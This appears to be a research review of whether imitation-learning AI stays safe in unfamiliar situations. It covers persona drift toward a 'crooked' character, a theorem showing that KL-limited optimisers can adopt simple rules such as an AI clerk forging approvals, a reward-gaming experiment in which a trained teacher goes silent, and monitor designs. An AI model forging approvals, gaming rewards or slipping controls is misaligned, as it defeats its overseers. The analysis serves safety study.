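Others have since argued that even badly designed training teaches skill, but that alignment leaves much less room for error. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still know more than before. But if the people rating a model's answers slightly prefer flattery, training will teach the model to flatter them.

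The other argument is that capable systems correct their own errors of skill but not their errors of value. If training leaves a model with a false habit of starting the answer to every logarithm problem with a 2, and the model uses such an answer to design a bridge, its figures won't agree and it will probably find the mistake. If training also leaves it with a desire to make people depend on it, no calculation will fail because of that desire. The model might decide to get rid of the desire, but it would base that decision on the values it already has. Similarly, a student whose adrenaline surges in an exam tries to calm down because the surge gets in the way of something the student wants, but few people try to make their desire for sex serve reproduction again.

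The evolution analogy has weaknesses. Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until recently. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Another critic argued that evolution built a reward system in the brain rather than specifying human values, which each person learns from experience.

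Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. The argument was prompted by a conjecture in a paper on training language models from human feedback, that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalises better than the model that writes them. Millidge offers several reasons to think judging is easier than doing. A reward model is often a small component on top of a much larger network, and works well without much training effort. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, and can tell when something has gone wrong, long before they are good at getting what they want. A judge can also be cautious and treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas someone trying to achieve a result in an uncertain world has to explore. Others add that alignment may only need to point existing skills in the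 right direction, which costs little. Training GPT-3 to predict text cost millions of dollars, but training it further to summarise text cost only thousands.

These are good reasons to expect a model to know what people would approve of in a new situation, but weaker reasons to expect it to act accordingly. Millidge acknowledges that researchers do not fully understand how to instil values in an agent, and warns that a powerful agent trained to earn high scores from a weaker reward model may find outcomes that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Soares likewise sees little reassurance in a model that answers moral questions correctly, because a system can understand a value without being motivated by it.

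Carlsmith gives two more reasons for optimism. First, people who treat strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which models behave well there. Those cases come mostly from post-trained models, however, so they are indirect evidence about pure imitators. Second, an AI can be safe without having exactly the right values, as long as it dependably rejects dangerous options when it gets them. The purchasing clerk needn't share the firm's whole outlook if it never forges an approval in the situations it actually reaches.

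### What changes for a pure imitator

Both sides of this dispute mostly have in mind an agent that acquired its own goals in training. A pure imitator differs from such an agent in several ways, most of which weaken Soares's case.

An imitator does better in training if it learns restraint, which is common in human behaviour. When a clerk in the training logs stops to ask the manager, a model that predicted the clerk would carry on gets a higher loss, just as it would for getting a sum wrong. So the argument that training teaches skill but not alignment doesn't apply to imitators in its original form.

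Some of the asymmetry remains, because arithmetic works the same way in every situation, whereas restraint depends on people. 4,000 plus 4,000 is still 8,000 when the ledger doesn't match the warehouse, but the logs may not show whether a clerk would still follow the sign-off rule after the manager has been unreachable for a week. In principle an imitator has to extrapolate human skill as well, since its task is to predict what a person would do, not what would work. But people usually try to do what works, so a model that understands the world can make a decent guess at a person's next move in a strange situation by working out what would solve the problem. That guess leaves out restraint, so an imitator that relied on such guesses more and more as the logs became less relevant would lose the clerks' restraint while keeping their competence. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect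 an imitator's restraint to fail first, but it is a conjecture about what models learn, and a model might instead learn to do what works but ask first if the situation is unusual.

The claim that drift would lead an imitator to resist shutdown or gather resources for its own ends is harder to defend, because it requires the imitator to have ends. Yudkowsky has worried that a system trained to predict people might try to make the world easier to predict. Quintin Pope replies, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that these systems predict without having prediction as a goal. People likewise see without making it their long-term aim to see well. If Pope is right, an imitator's only plans are those it attributes to the people it imitates. Those plans can still be dangerous, as Krueger argued, but the imitator would have no goal of its own to defend.

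The argument about self-correction also assumes that the system has a goal, although an imitator without one can still copy people who notice and fix their mistakes. The logs presumably include examples of clerks adding up a column again when the totals disagree, and they may also include examples of clerks admitting that they skipped a sign-off. But an imbalance in the accounts appears on the screen, and the payment system rejects an order with a missing account number, while an order with a forged approval goes through without an error message. So even an imitator equally good at both kinds of correction would be prompted to correct its errors of skill more often.

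This asymmetry comes from the imitator's surroundings, so the firm can reduce it. If the payment system refused any order over $5,000 without a code that only the manager could issue, an order that skipped sign-off would fail immediately, and the imitator would be back in a situation that clerks have often faced.

Developers can also try to extend the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) suggests training on decisions such as whether to evade human control, and how to run the world if the chance arises. It warns that this training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Imitation adds another difficulty because nobody has run the world. The examples would have to come from people saying what they would do, and people often describe their own conduct in a crisis too generously.

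### Inferring a character from its own output

To predict text well, a model has to infer who is writing. A letter about a missing payment continues one way if its author is an honest accountant and another way if the author is a fraudster. Over a long run, the imitator produces most of the text itself, so it uses its own earlier actions as evidence about the character it is imitating. A single slip can therefore change the character it infers, and with it many later actions.

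Branwen explored an extreme case in a 2022 story. As Cohen and Hutter retell its argument, an imitator of human text comes to treat its own recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues that story in the way it expects, by taking control of humanity. Branwen thought this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter make two replies. The first is that an imitator has no reason to prefer this explanation of its data, because people on Earth produced the data. Someone would have to set up the story deliberately, as the makers of ChaosGPT in effect did when they instructed an AI agent to destroy humanity. This reply is convincing for training but less so for use, when an AI did write the recent text. An imitator that has spent a month answering emails addressed to "the purchasing AI" would be right to infer that its character is an AI. It would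 then have to predict what an AI does next from what people have written about AIs, much of which is fiction about machines turning on their makers.

Their second reply is that a novelist can describe a takeover of the world but can't write a plan that would work. If someone connected the novelist's word processor to the internet, nothing would happen. This is a strong argument against expecting a takeover, though the experiments on transcendence, in which a model combined what different people knew, weaken it slightly. It hardly applies to crimes that writers understand, since a crime writer may well know how to get a false invoice past a purchasing department.

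The imitator's character can also change less dramatically, without any story about AI. Suppose 1% of the clerks in the logs were crooked and skipped a required sign-off on one order in 20, while the other 99% were honest and forgot it on one order in 1,000. If the imitator skips a sign-off, then by Bayes' rule the odds that it is imitating a crooked clerk rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. Its chance of skipping the sign-off on the next order rises from 0.15% to 1.7%. Its skill at purchasing need not change, because the crooked clerks may have been as good at purchasing as the honest ones.

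The "Waluigi" argument, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games, holds that changes like this tend to go one way. A villain can behave well for a long time to avoid suspicion, but a good character doesn't do villainous things, so bad behaviour is much stronger evidence of a bad character than good behaviour is of a good one. In the clerk's case, it takes 78 properly approved orders to cancel the effect of one skipped sign-off. If honest clerks never skipped a sign-off, no number of approved orders would be enough. Fiction may add to the effect, because stories more often reveal that a trusted character is a traitor than that an apparent traitor is trustworthy.

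But the asymmetry alone wouldn't make a perfect imitator worse over time. Each bad act greatly raises the probability of the crooked character, but bad acts are rare, and the common good acts each lower it slightly. When an imitator draws its actions from its own predictions, these effects balance exactly, so on average the probability is the same after each order as before it. The imitator would settle on the crooked character in 1% of very long runs, which is the share of crooked clerks in the logs.

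Drift upsets this balance because a real imitator also makes errors that come from none of its characters. For example, it might sometimes skip a sign-off because it has lost track of a long email thread. It then treats the skipped sign-off as evidence of dishonesty, so the odds of the crooked character rise on average. The Waluigi argument therefore works for an imitator whose errors look like wrongdoing.

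Most errors, such as a misspelt email or a wrong total, probably suggest a careless clerk more than a crooked one, and an imitator that infers carelessness from them will predict more mistakes. It can therefore spiral into incompetence as easily as into misconduct, depending on what the early errors look like. Someone inspecting the model might be able to tell which is happening. Zershaaneh Qureshi's account of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes work on "persona vectors", patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as maliciousness. Researchers find them by comparing examples with and without the trait, and can use them to monitor the trait or turn it up and down. It takes experiments to show whether models actually change character in this way.

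### When people are out of their depth

All of these arguments assume that an imitator goes wrong by departing from what a person would do, but Wei Dai questioned whether the person would do any better. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai observed that machine-learning systems tend to behave badly when their inputs differ from their training data, and saw no reason to expect human values to avoid this problem. If AI gave people great power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and the answers they drew from their values might be more or less random. AI might also offer temptations that people can't resist, or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai came to think that people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly in much of the space around it.

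One reader thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. Quick intuitions may well fail in new environments, but people can also reason explicitly and notice that something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both sometimes err in the same direction, and that one can overrule the other. Nazism and cults show that people can exploit this weakness in one another even without AI.

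Another reader trusted instinct more than reasoning, because a grand theory of society may imply that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age, and the only safeguard then is a gut feeling that this is monstrous. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience too, and asked what they would recommend if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient. Would it be acceptable to save the game and switch it off, with no intention of resuming it? Keeping it running is not obviously the safe choice, since that could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

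Neither reader disputed that people sometimes behave badly in unfamiliar situations. They disagreed mostly about how often, which matters a great deal for a drifting imitator. An imitator's circumstances can also be strange without any drift. An AI clerk might run day and night in a thousand copies that mostly email one another, whereas a human clerk goes home at night, has colleagues who might notice something odd, and can lose a job. If clerks are honest partly because they are tired, watched and afraid of dismissal, a perfect prediction of what one of them would do without those constraints might well include forging the manager's approval.

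Dai suggested getting round this by having an AI defer to idealised people, such as simulated people living in a safe, familiar environment with companions. They would be less exposed to manipulation and sudden power. A commenter worried that they would judge a crisis less well than the people in it, and another replied that they could choose whatever experiences they thought they needed. But nobody has recorded how idealised people behave, so an imitator learns from actual clerks. However accurately it predicts them, it can't show restraint that they would have lacked.

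## A formal result on imitators in unprecedented situations

The arguments so far all depend on what a model infers in situations its data don't cover. For one idealised imitator, this can be worked out fairly exactly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that when something happens for the first time, even an ideal reasoner must assign some probability to simple behaviour that no demonstrator has ever shown. An imitator acting alone might rarely behave that way, but a second system that searches the imitator's possible actions for high reward could find this behaviour and make it the norm.

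### An imitator made of programs

The idealised imitator is a Bayesian mixture of every computer program that could predict the next action from the history so far. A program n bits long starts with weight 2^−n. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the action, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

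Ray Solomonoff published this scheme, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964. No computer can run it exactly, because the list is infinite and some of the programs never finish. It is a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. Ilya Sutskever has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate its preference for short programs.

Suppose the purchasing clerks' logs contain 99,999 orders, and every order above $5,000 has a manager's sign-off. One program on the list, Honest, always requests sign-off above $5,000. Another, Turncoat, does the same until order 100,000, and from then on writes the approvals itself. Both programs give every action in the logs the same probability, so updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. If Turncoat is 20 bits longer than Honest, it starts with 1/2^20 of Honest's weight, about one millionth, and still has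 that fraction after 99,999 orders.

More data would help only if it included an order with a six-digit number, and by then the list would also contain a program that starts behaving differently at seven digits.

Order 100,000 is an unprecedented event, meaning one that a program can detect and that has not happened before in the imitator's history. Drift also produces such events. If the imitator's own mistakes lead the ledger to show more paper than the warehouse can hold, and no ledger has shown that before, many programs whose predictions matched throughout the logs may make different predictions about what comes next.

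### The theorem and its proof

Rewards are an imperfect measure of what people want, so when developers train an imitator further on rewards, the policy with the highest reward may be bad. For example, an agent might secure its reward permanently by taking over the system that hands it out. To prevent this, developers limit the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, which measures how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions would give an observer that the agent chose them rather than the imitator. The divergence is infinite if the agent might take an action that the imitator would never take, so the limit rules out such actions.

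That protection is only as good as the imitator. Suppose human clerks never forge an approval, but the imitator does so once in 1,000 decisions. The divergence between the two is extremely small in the direction that training controls. Yet an agent that forges at the same rate as the imitator has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the clerks.

Theorem 1 shows how large this gap can become after an unprecedented event. Choose any level of reward below the best that the agent could expect, judging by the mixture's own predictions. Then some policy is expected to earn more than that level, and its divergence from the imitator is less than Δ bits. Δ is the combined length of the code needed to recognise the event, compute the reward and specify the target level, plus a fixed amount for the search procedure. The proof goes as follows:

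1. Write a program that searches for a policy expected to earn more than the target.
2. For every program on the imitator's list, make a copy that behaves identically until the event happens and then follows the policy that the search finds. Each copy is at most Δ bits longer than its original, and it is on the list too, because the list contains every program.
3. Each copy therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ of its original's weight. It predicts exactly the same as the original until the event, so it still has that share when the event happens.
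4. The originals' weights add up to 1, so the copies' weights add up to at least 2^−Δ. From then on, the imitator gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.
5. An observer can therefore collect, on average, no more than Δ bits of evidence that the agent is following the high-reward policy and not the imitator.

Δ does not depend directly on how much the imitator has trained, how long the run lasts or how scrupulous the demonstrators were. The theorem would hold even if the demonstrators would never behave this way.

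The figure of 20 bits is only illustrative. A program that searches for good plans is surely longer, since 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. If the program took 200 bits, the copies' guaranteed weight would be only about one part in 10^60. But a divergence limit of 139 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) would still allow the switch, and long runs can easily reach limits of that size because divergence adds up. An agent allowed to diverge by 0.02 nats per token can diverge by 200 nats over 10,000 tokens.

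Developers can't solve the problem by collecting data until every simple event has happened. According to Proposition 2, the simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex as the history lengthens, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The proof needs only a step counter, because "it is now step T" is first true at step T, and some later value of T always has a very short description. For example, an imitator that has seen a million orders can wait for order 10 million, while one that has seen a billion can wait for order 10 billion. Written as a power of ten, the larger number takes only about one more bit to describe.

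The proposition doesn't guarantee that such an event will come soon, and order 10 billion may never arrive. But simple new events also happen without anyone waiting for them. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent whose task isn't urgent can imitate faithfully until something new happens and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

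### How selection amplifies a small probability

If the self-approval rule has a weight of one in a million, an imitator acting alone will follow it in about one in a million of the runs that reach order 100,000. A quantilizer, which samples from the top-scoring fraction q of the imitator's actions, can follow it more often, because its guarantee only caps its expected harm at 1/q times the imitator's. With q = 0.001, it could follow the rule up to 1,000 times as often as the imitator, or in about one run in 1,000. It would reach that limit if every run that followed the rule scored in the top thousandth, which is plausible if the score measures how quickly the shelves fill up.

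That calculation assumes that the quantilizer chooses once, among whole runs. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the clerk example shows why. Suppose adopting the rule takes two successive actions, and the imitator gives each a probability of 1/1,024, so the probability of both is about one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses afresh at each action can raise each probability to about 98%, so it could adopt the rule about 95% of the time.

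A limit on KL divergence applies to an average, so it can be looser than a quantilizer of similar strength. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 diverges from its base by at most about 10 bits. An agent with a KL limit of 10 bits could follow the 20-bit rule in about 55% of runs and imitate faithfully in the rest. With a limit of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, it could follow the rule in every run.

Some other limits are worse still, such as a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same outcome. Under this limit, the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximise expected reward, even if the imitator copied people perfectly.

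Selection from imperfect imitators has had mixed results in practice. Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, an agent had to drive a car out of a valley but received points for being further to the right, so a pure optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers did better than optimisers in all three games, but only one quantilizer clearly did better than plain imitation, with q = 0.01 in a game about hopping.

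### A teacher that learnt to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything like the theorem happens in a real model, using the base version of Mixtral, a text-predicting language model. In a chat between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model scored the reply. Over each 256-token chat, the agent could diverge from Mixtral's own predictions for the teacher by a total of either 10 or 20 nats.

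Developers more often apply a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Cohen and colleagues tried this first but couldn't find a penalty that worked. The agent either found a high-reward strategy and pursued it despite the penalty, or learnt nothing.

With 20 nats, the teacher learnt to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence took so few tokens that many more replies fitted into the chat. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish mutual silence, which then took little of the budget to maintain. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make sure that every reply was empty, but it still used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

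Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of chats from the original Mixtral and the trained agents. The less heavily trained teacher won every comparison.

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

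Roughly speaking, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent routinely do something that Mixtral would do once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose text Mixtral learnt from. However, nobody measured how common such conversations are in the training data.

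Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the chats without raising the total divergence budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Once an agent has used some of its budget to switch to a simple pattern, a longer chat mostly gives it more time to follow that pattern.

The resulting silence was simple and unlike human teaching, but it wasn't dangerous competence. The experiment supports the idea that a small budget is enough to push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there, but it doesn't test whether that pattern could be a capable plan. The theorem relies on high-reward policies being simple because "maximise the reward" takes little code, whereas silence is simple in itself. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify this part of the argument,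 and that both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to show the full predicted failure.

### Why an imitator alone may still be safe

The theorem is about an optimiser that developers keep close to an imitator. It doesn't predict that an imitator will start optimising when it drifts. It also doesn't show that a drifting imitator is safe, because it sets a minimum weight for simple inhuman behaviour but no maximum.

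Many other simple rules, such as repeating the last action or placing no more orders, also get some weight after an unprecedented event. These take less code than searching for the best possible plan, so an ideal imitator that went wrong would probably be more likely to follow one of them than to pursue reward skilfully. The self-approval rule is more worrying because it needs no search. Turncoat gets all its purchasing skill from Honest, and its extra code only has to recognise the event and change one rule. Losing a restraint may therefore take about as little extra code as stopping work, and the theorem doesn't establish which is more likely.

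Cohen and Hutter, two of the theorem's four authors, also argue that pure imitators are probably existentially safe, which is compatible with the theorem. They think models that turn inhuman only in special contexts are unlikely because they are needlessly complicated. The copies in the proof of Theorem 1 are such models, and their extra length is the complication. Twenty extra bits make such behaviour very rare in an imitator that only samples from its predictions, but an optimiser can make it routine by using 20 bits of its budget.

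Cohen and Hutter also point out that a reinforcement learner might understand exactly what people want and still choose its actions to get reward. An imitator uses its understanding of people to choose what to do, so the better it understands them, the more human its behaviour should be.

The result is less reassuring when there are many imitators. If a million copies of the clerk each reached order 100,000, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of adopting the self-approval rule, the chance that at least one would adopt it would be about 63%. But a forged approval is much less serious than the extinction that Cohen and Hutter discuss, and a plan for taking over the world would probably need far more than 20 extra bits.

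It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to real networks. A trained network doesn't keep a weighted list of every program, so it might give Turncoat's behaviour a much higher or lower probability than an ideal mixture would. One reader of the paper also doubted that imitation breaks down before reward does, since an agent that can work out what earns reward in a new situation can probably work out what normal behaviour would be there too. Another replied that reward can be extended further than imitation, because curing malaria would be good even if some of the steps were things no person would normally do. This reply seems right for many ambitious tasks, which are the ones where people would most want to go beyond imitation.

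### Imitators that stop or ask for help

A Bayesian imitator averages its explanations of the demonstrator even when they disagree. Handing over control in those cases would avoid both breakdown and competent misconduct. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this. It considers only the leading explanations and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

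Suppose two explanations of the clerks' behaviour remain. In a strange situation, one gives a 90% probability to phoning the supplier and 10% to reordering, while the other gives 30% and 70%. The imitator phones 30% of the time, reorders 10% of the time and asks a human clerk the remaining 60% of the time. Honest gives forging an approval a probability of zero, so if it is one of the leading explanations, the imitator never forges one on its own initiative, whatever probability Turncoat gives to forgery.

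An explanation counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every likelier explanation, where α is a small number that the designer sets. If the true explanation starts with weight w, it remains a leading explanation forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The imitator asks for help less and less often, though it may never stop. Unlike most earlier theory on imitation, these results hold in a world that never resets, so they cover a clerk that can't undo an order.

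Events that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, but the numerical guarantees are very weak. With 10 possible actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the true explanation stays among the leaders with probability at least 99%. But the limit on questions would let the imitator ask at every step for more than 10^20 steps. Over 400 steps, the guarantee keeps the probability of a bad event below 1% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is less than one in a number with hundreds of millions of digits.

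In a small simulation, the imitator needed far less help. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible explanations of how a human agent chose for them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. But its list included the true explanation, which Cohen and colleagues recognise is often unrealistic when the imitator is copying a real person. The designer also has to choose α without knowing w.

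The 2025 paper proposes using this cautious imitator to limit an optimiser. As long as the true explanation stays among the imitator's top-ranked explanations, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so staying close to the imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator. The optimiser must be allowed to decline to act, because the imitator may sometimes give every available action too little probability. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently. Comparing several trained models might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant explanations.

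*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes another design, which makes an optimiser more cautious about unprecedented events. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L, a very large loss, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, it lets a trusted mentor act instead. For a one-in-a-million chance of permanent disaster to trigger this, L would have to be about two million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it.

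The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them, which can take up a lot of their time. With the schedule used in the proof, and an agent that gives a reward 100 steps away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. The agent's safety also depends on how safely its mentors act, and a mentor may misjudge an unprecedented situation.

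*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that stops without asking anyone. It learns from records of an expert's situations and actions in one environment, and from records of only the situations the same expert encountered in a new environment. For the clerk, the second set might be screenshots from another branch of the firm without the keystrokes. The imitator picks one policy to follow and a small group of others, called validators, all of which fit the first set of records equally well. It follows its chosen policy until any validator would take a different action, then stops.

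A small group of validators is enough because of a symmetry. Suppose we draw 99 validators and one more policy at random from the same pool. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the imitator, so the chance that the extra policy disagrees before any validator does is at most 1%. A result from game theory extends this argument to any policy in the pool, including the expert's true policy, which was not drawn at random.

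The method guarantees that the imitator rarely stops in the environment where it trained, and that in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the total penalty for a run is bounded, the number of records needed does not grow with the length of the task. With a million candidate policies and a tolerance of 5%, the method would then need roughly 5,500 records of each kind, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It can need many more if the expert acts partly at random.

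This could prevent drift, because the imitator should usually stop before it does something the expert wouldn't have done. But the method needs records of the expert in the new environment, and none exist for a truly unprecedented situation. The imitator may also stop almost immediately in such a situation, since Goel and colleagues limit unnecessary stops only in the training environment. Their measure of performance ignores everything after a stop, so a clerk that stopped ordering a hospital's insulin would receive no further penalty.

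## Experiments with imitators in driving, robotics and chess

Driving models, robot controllers and a small chess-playing language model are among the closest things to pure imitators that researchers have tested in unfamiliar situations. Nearly all of their recorded failures are failures of competence. But many of these failures are smooth and confident, and some would injure people on a real road. In a few cases, the model still had the skill it seemed to have lost.

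### Cars that stall, miss turns and crash

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that a cloned car sometimes stopped, for instance at a red light, and then had trouble setting off again. They called this the inertia problem. They had trained the car in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recordings of a scripted driver that had direct access to the positions of everything around it. The cloned car had only a camera image, its own speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right".

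The cause is that in the recordings, a driver who is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next. Suppose a car waits at a light for 30 seconds and the log stores ten frames a second. The right action is to stay put in 299 of those 300 frames, so a model that learns "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right 99.7% of the time without using the light. This rule is nearly harmless during training, because the demonstrator drives off anyway and the next frame shows a moving car. When the model is driving, following the rule keeps the speed at zero, so the car may stay stopped until the run times out.

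Codevilla and colleagues found that adding recordings could worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings, because most driving repeats a few simple behaviours and variety grows more slowly than the amount of data. Performance improved when they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual cues such as the colour of traffic lights. A follow-up, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), trained an explicit stop-or-go signal. This removed most of the stalls but left some at traffic lights. On busier roads, the movement of other vehicles could get a stalled car moving again.

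Stopping is not in itself a sign of restraint. A stalled car looks like the purchasing clerk that can't reconcile its books and places no more orders, but the car isn't being careful. It would stay stopped on a level crossing for the same reason it stays stopped at a green light.

Today's driving models are much stronger, but they still fail when they have to keep driving after their own mistakes. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six leading models on 269 turns in three simulators built from recordings of real streets. Some of the six had also been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, so not all are pure imitators. On NAVSIM, the benchmark developers mostly use, a model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded frame, and the four models with NAVSIM scores planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the six models drove in the simulators, they passed 36% of turns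 on average, and none passed more than 68% in any simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

The difference comes partly from drift. When one of the models planned from positions that the human driver had reached, its plan strayed more than the allowed distance from the human's path in 2–3% of frames inside a junction, compared with 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. Small heading errors can make a model fail a turn. When the car was rotated by 4° as it entered the junction, towards whichever side each model handled worse, the models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°. The models then passed 36 of those turns, compared with three when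 the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction.

So a model can keep nearly all of its skill at turning and still leave the road, and this kind of incompetence doesn't look like noise. Between 38% and 48% of the failed turns, depending on the simulator, ended with the car leaving the road. About a tenth ended in a collision with another vehicle in which the model was at fault. In the rest, the car missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction.

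Drift doesn't always lead to more drift, though. When the researchers started the cars at a slight angle or at the wrong speed, the models had corrected the error by 10 metres before the junction, and on straight roads most of the models steered back after drifting.

Gao and colleagues also tried to teach recovery. They started from a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on driving logs raised this to 51%, and corrections gathered with DAgger raised it to 76%. They then deliberately pushed the car off its line and trained the model on steering back. The resulting model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But when it drove unaided, it passed no more turns than before. The errors engineers introduce may be poor substitutes for the ones an imitator makes.

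The collisions matter most for judging whether a supposedly benign failure is benign. Gao and colleagues cite tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in which another vehicle is stopped, oncoming or crossing. Two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of the runs. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example of how such a crash can happen. A car ahead brakes, but the cloned car keeps to its plan of going straight on in the centre of the lane as the gap closes, and hits it from behind. Human drivers seldom let a gap get that short, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to respond. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports the same mismatch for another model, which came far closer to colliding when it drove by itself than the drivers in its training data tended to.

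A model can predict recorded driving better and still crash more. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts a lane-keeping model to city driving and compares several ways of training it. The version trained longest on logs predicted recorded driving best among closely related versions, but it also added the most scenes that scored zero because of an at-fault failure. The final version did better overall but still had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs. It mostly hit crossing or oncoming traffic in left turns and stationary vehicles in right turns.

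All of this happened in simulators, so nobody was hurt. On a real road, a car that drives into oncoming traffic can kill people even if it isn't pursuing an unintended goal.

### Erratic and smooth failures in robots

If drift usually led to incoherence, a simple monitor could protect people by watching for jitter. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on robots in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. They divide failures into erratic and smooth ones. In an erratic failure, the robot's plans keep changing, as when it wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, then hits it. In a smooth failure, the robot acts consistently but makes no progress, as when it stalls, wanders off or confidently puts an object down in the wrong place.

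Their robots used diffusion policies, a kind of imitator that starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. On one task, closing a box, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in the demonstrations and 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes and shapes.

The detector for erratic failures compares the policy's successive plans, which overlap because such a policy plans further ahead than it acts. The policy might plan sixteen movements, carry out eight and plan again, so the second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments. If the two keep differing, the detector raises an alarm. It caught about 99% of the erratic failures in the box task, but only 44% of failures in tests where most were smooth. Adding a second detector, a vision-language model that used video of the robot to assess whether it was making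 progress, raised that to 93%, but also led to more false alarms and a slower response.

The result for smooth failures suggests that we can't rely on a drifting imitator to act confused. Watching for unfamiliarity instead can produce false alarms. Three detectors that compared what the robot saw with familiar images flagged every run with the unfamiliar boxes, including the 41% that would have succeeded, so a robot that stopped to ask for help whenever it was flagged would have been safe but almost useless with those boxes.

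Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, go a step further and try to steer the robot back. They point out that imitators can fail even in situations like those in their training data, because small errors build up. To find where this happens, they built a realistic virtual copy of the robot's workspace and disturbed the policy there by moving or turning objects and adding noise to its actions. They collected about 500 runs per task, about 40% of which failed. They used these runs to train a network to predict a score for the worst moment in the rest of a run, based on whether the target stayed in view, looked familiar and was in a good position to grasp. When the predicted score fell towards zero, the system slightly adjusted the robot's next movement to raise it. With these adjustments, policies that had failed when disturbed succeeded consistently on a real robot arm.

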